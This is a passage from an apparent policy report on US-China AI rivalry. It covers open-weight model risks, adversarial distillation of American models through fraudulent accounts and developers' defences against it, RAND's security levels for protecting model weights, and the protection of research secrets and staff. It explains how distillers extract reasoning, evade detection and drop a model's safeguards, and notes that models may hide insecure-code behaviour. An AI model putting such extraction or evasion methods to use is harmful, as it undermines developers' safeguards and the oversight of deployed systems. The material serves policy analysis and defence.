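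The comparison with telephone equipment is also weaker because that equipment needs updates and repairs from its maker, which gives the maker continuing access to the network. A downloaded model is a file that its user can run on a computer with no outside connection, and neither Zhipu nor Beijing can switch it off. The model could still behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, such as writing less secure code in certain circumstances. The committees list this risk among their findings, and it is a reason to test models carefully before letting them run software or handle private records.

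Dependence on future versions is a separate risk. The committees describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state investment funds and subsidised computing, to make the world rely on Chinese technology. They cite researchers at a state academy who wrote about combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. Low prices alone do not prove a political strategy, because American technology companies have also sold below cost to win customers. A user who objects to a new licence can keep the old model, although it will gradually fall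 behind newer ones.

The report's twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that customers can find out what they are running. They propose no restrictions on American releases and want a national effort to build open American models. Congress advanced a bill with a similar aim in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Washington would then be encouraging companies to publish weights that anyone in China could download, while still requiring licences for the chips that trained them.

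### Beijing considers its own limits

China may limit foreign access to its most advanced AI models. In the summer of 2026, its commerce ministry spent about a month discussing possible limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered models the companies had not yet released. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, adds that officials discussed open models as well as closed ones. They also considered tougher penalties for leaking or stealing the technology.

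The reported reasons resemble Washington's. Chinese officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of the most advanced technology, and the abilities of American models such as Mythos had made them more anxious. But a limit would damage the strategy the House committees describe, because Chinese companies have won foreign users largely by giving their models away.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found accounts of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars, but no decision or published regulation. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In November, the House committees still wrote only that Beijing had reportedly considered restrictions.

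A Chinese ban would only slowly affect countries that use Chinese models as insurance against Washington. They could keep every model they had already downloaded, but would get no better ones from China. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, so their developers would have to find another base for the next version or train one themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing's position could change if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

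## Can a rival copy a model by questioning it?

A developer that keeps its weights private still sells the model's answers, and a competitor can use those answers to train a model of its own. Researchers call this distillation. The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the one that trains on them is the student. Distillation does not require the teacher's weights, so keeping them secret does not prevent it.

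Most distillation is uncontroversial. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2015 as a way to make a small, cheap model perform nearly as well as a large one. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, and OpenAI offers tools that help its customers do the same. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use, often through fraudulent accounts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how they do it and how much they may gain from it.

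### How a student learns from answers

To write a sentence, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In Hinton's version of distillation, the student sees all the teacher's probabilities, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ p × log q

Here p is the probability the teacher gives a token, q is the probability the student gives the same token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

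Suppose a teacher model gives "rain" a 60 per cent chance of following the words "Tomorrow we expect", "snow" 30 per cent and "fog" 10 per cent. A student model trained on these numbers learns all three from one example. A paying customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so the customer's student model learns from that word alone. But over many answers "rain" will appear about 60 per cent of the time, and the student will end up with much the same probabilities. An outsider can therefore make up for the hidden numbers by asking far more questions.

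Style is the easiest thing to copy because every answer displays it. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers often rated the small models as highly as ChatGPT. But the small models hardly improved on tests of skills that the training examples did not cover, and the researchers concluded that starting from a better base model would help more than imitating ChatGPT.

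Methods are harder to learn from answers alone. If a student model asks a teacher model whether 3,599 is prime, it learns almost nothing from the reply "no". If the teacher also writes that 3,599 is 60² − 1, and therefore 59 × 61, the student gets a method it can use on other numbers. Modern models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many American developers hide this text from customers, partly to make distillation harder.

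According to CNAS, a student's developer can also use the teacher to write new practice problems, remove errors from training data, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the good ones. Grading by the teacher is especially useful for tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

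### What distillation saves, and what the student still needs

Distillation saves a rival much of the work of collecting expert examples and finding out which training methods produce good reasoning, but the rival still needs a base model and the chips to train and run it.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how much the base model matters. The company trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on the same 800,000 or so examples, most of them generated by R1, and tested them on an American school mathematics competition.

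| Model | Size (billions of weights) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% |
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight base model by reinforcement learning without R1's examples, and it scored 47.0 per cent. The same model trained on R1's examples scored about 26 percentage points higher. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with full access to its reasoning, and mathematics problems have answers that are easy to check. The experiment doesn't show how much a company that already has a strong model would gain if it could only question a rival's model through an account.

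Anthropic has tested how much hiding a model's full reasoning hinders distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full text therefore reduces the gain from distillation, but a student can still do well with summaries. Measuring the whole gain would also require the score of the same student trained without any of Claude's data.

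Nobody has measured how much distillation improved a leading Chinese model. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train the model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need the company's base model and private training data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but their developers may have distilled these useful skills from American models or simply concentrated on them.

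### The February 2026 disclosure

The most detailed evidence from a company is *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
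| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

The companies bought access through resellers, since Anthropic does not serve customers in China. Anthropic detected the campaigns from tens of thousands of similar requests, spread over many accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, though any single request could look innocent. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours.

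OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and get around its restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name a company.

These accounts all come from competitors with an interest in restrictions. They are still good evidence of what the Chinese companies tried to do, but weaker evidence of what they gained. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS notes that even a third of this would be many times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent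 of the exchanges, or roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, while MiniMax, another of the three companies, accounted for nearly four-fifths. The disclosure is therefore much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, whose models had caused most of the alarm in Washington.

Distilled text is also a small part of a model's training data. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Lambert's highest estimate of the distilled text for all three companies together is less than 3 per cent of that. A small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training, as the R1 experiment showed, but only because the base model has already learned from the rest.

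### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, adopted the companies' accusation as the government's own. In a memorandum quoted in Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), he described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. He promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop good defensive practices, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. He also argued that distilled models rest on "fragile foundations" and may prove unreliable as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

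The memorandum said the government had its own information but revealed little about it. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), a supporter of sanctions acknowledged that the debate still depended on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public record did not show how important distillation was to any one developer.

In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and lists the American models each allegedly used. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development and think the Chinese government probably knew of it. The Next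 Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that knowing about the campaigns does not mean the government directed them.

The agencies base the "core" claim mainly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS reasons similarly that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such companies to invest so much in something that did not work. This is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show how good the models would have been without it, because a company will also pay for data that saves it a few months.

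Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of those models existed. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but then the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing anyone to adapt it.

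The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run. The distilled data may have cost little. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's mid-range models at the time, the DeepSeek traffic that Anthropic detected would have cost less than $60,000, though the total across all providers is unknown and could be much larger. Most of the cost missing from the $5.6 million is for research, including the research that American companies paid for to develop their models.

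*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that Chinese developers also buy training data from American firms, and the House Homeland Security Committee made a similar finding in November. An improvement that looks like the result of distillation could therefore have come from data that a Chinese company bought openly.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The company restricts access to Claude's reasoning, uses automated filters to recognise attempts to extract it, and sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

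Anthropic puts the filters' false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. That could still mean up to a thousand wrongly blocked requests per million honest ones, and the company has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. Some developers had to rewrite software that used Claude. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers. It warned that they will move to less protected models if other companies do not adopt similar defences, so distillation may fall sharply at one company without falling much overall.

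The three agencies recommend a less visible defence, in which developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. A hospital or engineering firm that could complain or go elsewhere if it were blocked might instead act on a degraded answer.

Developers also have trouble identifying their users. Many customers reach American models through cloud companies or through services that pass requests to several providers, and each provider sees only part of a campaign. Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' questions and answers with the models' developers. Banks and hospitals value that promise, but the secrecy also hides distillers. In China, resellers known as "transfer stations" serve ordinary programmers and translators as well as AI companies, which mixes their traffic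 before it reaches an American server.

If developers pooled what they know, they could spot a campaign that no single company would notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But their lawyers worry that cooperation among competitors could breach antitrust law, and that privacy law limits what the companies may share. CNAS suggests sharing digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves, and wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that this is legal, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

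### The proposed penalties

Supporters of sanctions argue that defences alone cannot work because anyone caught distilling a model loses only an account. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026, would add penalties. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks", along with the resellers that supplied their fraudulent accounts. Officials would publish a list of attackers and vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their American assets.

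The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Zhou found in October that the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Zhou also cites comments by David Sacks suggesting that companies' better defences made government action less urgent.

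An Entity List designation may not achieve much. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet the three agencies accuse it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. CNAS notes that the list may not cover answers sent over a network, since BIS did not count them as exports. A listing would, however, make it harder for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to buy the chips they still need to train on the answers they collect. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) supports listing partly for this reason. In a later memo, IAPS criticises the White House for leaving chips out of its April plan.

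CNAS and Just Security want the president to use emergency powers to bar American companies from serving named developers, so that their models' answers don't reach those developers. Such an order could conflict with the exemption for "informational materials" that Anthropic's customer cited against the June directive. American companies would also still have to recognise customers who hide their identity. Just Security would therefore begin with the Entity List, then restrict cloud services and sanction individual researchers and resellers, and freeze the developers' assets only if the campaigns continued.

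Full sanctions would affect many companies that have never distilled a model. An American business that builds on a Chinese open model might have to stop paying the model's developer or renewing a licence, and cloud companies would have to screen more customers. Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths again. Just Security argues that the president's freedom to withhold sanctions would give Washington leverage. That freedom would also let a president trade the sanctions away, as Washington did with the affiliates rule, which it suspended.

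### Is it theft?

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". A longer reply, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), argues that Washington has relabelled a common technique as theft because Chinese companies use it well. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley did much the same when they trained Alpaca and Vicuna on the output of OpenAI's models. Those were small research projects whose makers disclosed where their data came from, but they show that training on another company's answers did not count as a security threat in 2023.

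Fudan's other example of a double standard is weaker. The American company behind Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and did not disclose this at first. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, so Cursor did not need false accounts to get them.

Fudan also argues that distillation cannot explain Chinese advances in model design, such as DeepSeek's methods for reducing the memory and computing needed to process long texts. A teacher model's answers do not reveal how to build a more efficient model, so these advances are evidence of independent research, but they don't rule out heavy distillation in later training, when a model learns to reason and write code. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

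American developers also trained on work they had no permission to use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading about 7 million pirated books. Before the settlement, a California court had found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but it let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. By the same reasoning, a rival that distilled a model would be at fault for using false accounts, not for training on the answers. There is no clear precedent on whether training on the answers of a competitor's model infringes the competitor's intellectual property, and treating those answers as trade secrets would be new.

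Just Security replies that the case for sanctions does not depend on American companies' innocence, because the government has its own interest in keeping these abilities from the Chinese military. A distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards, because the distiller can leave out every answer in which the original refused to help, and the filters around the original stay on the American company's servers. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled leading American models' hacking abilities, which may help explain how the company caught up with Mythos Preview so quickly.

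This security argument would apply equally to a Chinese company that bought the same answers with the developer's permission. But the bill relies on whether a company broke the developer's terms of service. Critics cited in July by the Taiwanese news service Sun Media point out that these terms are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. By editing its terms, an AI company could therefore help decide who faces federal sanctions, and the government might rely largely on that company's evidence. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, protect open-source and safety research, and require officials to publish a summary of the evidence against each company they name.

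## How are weights, research secrets and skilled people protected?

A rival that steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, rather than the some it would get by distilling the model, and skips the training that chip controls try to prevent. Training a model like Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per weight, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, and three eight-chip H200 servers have about 3.4 terabytes. A stolen closed model of the same size would also run on three of these servers, so the 40,000 or so H200s that China had legally received by November 2026 could hold more than 1,600 copies of it.

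*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, found that a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use stolen weights, and may be able to infer the architecture from the file. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. The thief can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account.

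A thief who stole a model's weights would still need servers to run it. Three might be enough for a hacking unit, but an army or an economy would need thousands. The weights do not include the training data or a record of which experiments failed, so they would give limited help in building a successor, apart from any help the model itself could provide. The stolen model would also soon be out of date unless the thief could steal each new version.

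### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including stolen passwords, software flaws, eavesdropping, break-ins, compromised suppliers and bribed staff. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
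| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can each run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the data leaving it, four independent layers |
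| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage with no outside connection (except for models in use), protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND says a system at any of the first four security levels should "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to withstand, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

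A company can't make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another, because a thief needs only one way in, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that AI researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which even SL2 forbids.

The large size of a weights file helps the defender. If hardware limits the data leaving a storage system to one megabyte per second, copying 2.8 terabytes takes 32 days. At four bytes per token, the same connection could still carry about 250,000 tokens of answers per second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little effect on customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

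The experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some believed SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted only a few tens of people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. They agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, but it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

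### The level that developers have reached

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's standard, which is meant partly to keep others from stealing the model's weights. The level number is from Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The standard did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

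Anthropic's safety policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the new policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. He would be surprised if Anthropic did not try hard to do at least what it thinks every company should have to do.

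The most recent outside judgement came in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, says in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) that neither company fully meets even SL3, which is well below what they would need against a state such as China.

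The ratings rest on anonymous sources, and RAND did not design its levels as a formal pass-or-fail standard. But the ratings fit the companies' own statements, since neither company claims it can keep out a determined state. RAND counted one or two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, and those leaks came from people with legitimate access. Public evidence of thefts is a poor guide to how secure the companies are, because most advanced intruders go undetected for years, according to RAND.

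Because RAND defines its security levels by what attackers can do, a company that keeps the same defences drops to a lower level as attackers improve. AI is speeding this up. In September 2026 participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Three months later OpenAI's models took over a British test network that was better defended than earlier test networks. Criminals with such tools may soon be able to do what RAND in 2024 expected only states to do.

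AI companies have been hiring people with intelligence experience and restricting access to their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

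### What strong security costs, and who should pay

RAND does not estimate the cost of SL4 or SL5, but the measures they require give some idea of it. At SL4, a company may have to change how it builds data centres, because it can no longer trust ordinary software and hardware at critical points. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

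Slower research may matter more to a company in a race. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites research that found better methods halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If tighter security slowed one company's progress by a quarter, after two years its methods would have halved the requirement 2.25 times instead of three, and it would need about 1.7 times as much computing power as an unrestricted competitor for the same performance.

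Strong security also makes a company less open. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level limits foreign travel, requires reviews of publications and social media, and requires personal relationships to be reported. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. The fifth level adds on-site living quarters and forbids remote work on the secrets. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that these measures would be costly and that strong protection was necessary, but disagreed over whether the benefit was worth the cost.

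Supporters of public funding argue that much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to prevent the theft. The government also has secure facilities, vetting systems and knowledge of foreign spies that no company can buy. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for data centres at that level.

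Anthropic's argument about competitors is also an argument for a legal requirement, since a rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of acting first. The European Union's AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a 2025 California law makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law requires a specific RAND security level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that experts want more government oversight and investment.

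Opponents can reply that taxpayers should not pay to protect some of the world's most valuable companies, and that an agency guarding a company's models gains influence over the company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives developers reason to worry about that influence. RAND itself warned that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the third level for research secrets with what security-conscious defence contractors already do, so a government could reasonably require something similar for weights now. Requiring SL5 wouldn't be useful until someone has worked out how to run a commercial model under it, which a government could help to fund.

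### Ideas, trade secrets and skill

Stolen methods can weaken chip controls too. At the rate of progress above, a rival whose methods are a year behind needs about 2.8 times as many chips for the same result, and stealing that year's improvements would remove this disadvantage. The methods would also help with every model it trained afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But a rival without enough chips, data and engineers could do little with the methods except pass them on.

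How quickly this knowledge leaks depends on its form. Competitors can use published ideas immediately, as they could when Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper in 2017. Companies have since become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

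Trade secrets, such as training methods, data recipes and chip designs, can last for weeks or years. They don't last as long when customers can see their effects. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek, but o1 had already shown that the approach worked. Factory secrets are harder to observe from outside, but staff can leak them. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the leak of memory-chip technology to China's CXMT.

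A rival may also find the same idea independently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Export controls can hardly keep a state from getting so little computing power. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and finding out which ones takes far more chips. Proven recipes and records of failures are therefore especially valuable to steal, and they fit in a short document. The one-megabyte-per-second limit that would make copying the weights take a month would let a page of text through in a few thousandths of a second.

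Some skills, such as knowing why a training run has become unstable or how to get more working chips from each wafer, are hard to write down, so they spread mainly when people move. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined China's SMIC in 2017, and SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips about two years later. He couldn't have done this alone, but his experience probably saved SMIC a good deal of trial and error. Scher thinks the people who can advance frontier AI probably number in the tens of thousands, so each move matters more than it would in a larger field.

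Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried most about recruited insiders, planted applicants and employees who say too much at a conference or a party. The main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that each person sees only the part they need. This is an informal habit at the second level, but at the fourth, encryption separates the parts, so a planted employee could reach only one of them. Dividing research this way is difficult because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

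### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the best-known person convicted of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems and software that connect thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

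Google did not notice the copying for about nineteen months. In December 2023 it detected new uploads he had made from China. He told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and resigned soon afterwards. Google then learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investors' event in Beijing. It searched its older logs and found records of the earlier uploads, which no one had checked until then.

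Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but wide access does make unusual copying harder to notice. Ding was an ordinary employee with business ambitions, the kind of insider that RAND's third security level should stop. A trained agent would probably have been more careful. The conviction came more than three years after he began copying files, so it may deter others but could not undo anything Chinese companies had already learned.

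### Licences, screening and investment rules

The main American control on what foreign employees may learn is the deemed-export rule, under which an employer may need an export licence to show them controlled technology. The rule uses the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. American permanent residents are exempt. A company sponsoring a foreigner for an H-1B skilled-worker visa must state whether the job requires such a licence.

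The rule affects chip companies more than model developers. The control list covers much of the technology for designing and making chips, although BIS exempted deemed exports from its October 2023 licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The list doesn't cover the training methods of general-purpose models, and BIS removed the entry for model weights in November 2026. An American AI company therefore generally doesn't need a licence to share its training methods with a Chinese researcher on its staff. The June 2026 directive went much further, briefly shutting Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's newest models.

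Visa officers also screen applicants. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Companies do their own vetting, but American law limits how far they may treat lawful residents differently because of their citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a claim that it had exceeded those limits while trying to comply with export rules.

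The government has less power over publication. Export rules exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, and under a 1985 presidential directive such research should remain unrestricted wherever possible. Research-security rules instead attach conditions to federal grants. Applicants must disclose their foreign ties, and a 2022 law bars them from foreign talent programmes that the government considers malign. These rules mainly affect universities, but most frontier training methods are now held by companies that don't need the grants.

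Investors can give a start-up advice, contacts and help with hiring as well as money, so the United States also restricts outbound investment. Since January 2025 the Treasury has banned Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems that are meant for military or mass-surveillance use, or that are trained with more than 10^25 operations. For other systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, investors must notify the Treasury. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so its training compute alone would have required only a notification. In any case, a Chinese hedge fund paid for V3. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law, extended it to more technologies and countries, and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new rules.

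### Foreign-born researchers, and China's travel limits

Tighter screening could deprive the United States of many of the people who give it its lead. The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

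An employer that excluded all Chinese citizens might prevent a case like Ding's, but it would also lose many honest researchers, some of whom would take their skills to a Chinese competitor. Suspicion alone can also drive researchers away. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. In a survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country.

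Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Visa policy is only one possible cause, since China also has better laboratories and better-paid jobs than it did in 2017. But in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visa petitions, which smaller companies and universities will find especially hard to pay.

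Beijing is trying to keep its experts from taking knowledge abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, Beijing barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

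Such limits may keep some secrets in China, but they also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and give ambitious ones a reason to leave early. The limits matter less for people who have built their careers at home. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

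## Have the controls slowed rival states?

Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have come if the United States had sold China every chip and machine it wanted. Chinese companies would have improved under any policy, and American companies would probably still have led because they had more money and an earlier start. Analysts have to rely on indirect indicators, each of which can change for reasons unrelated to the controls.

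| Indicator | What to expect if the controls work | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | A small Chinese share | American companies spend more on data centres |
| Lag between comparable models | A long or growing lag | Differences in staff, data and methods |
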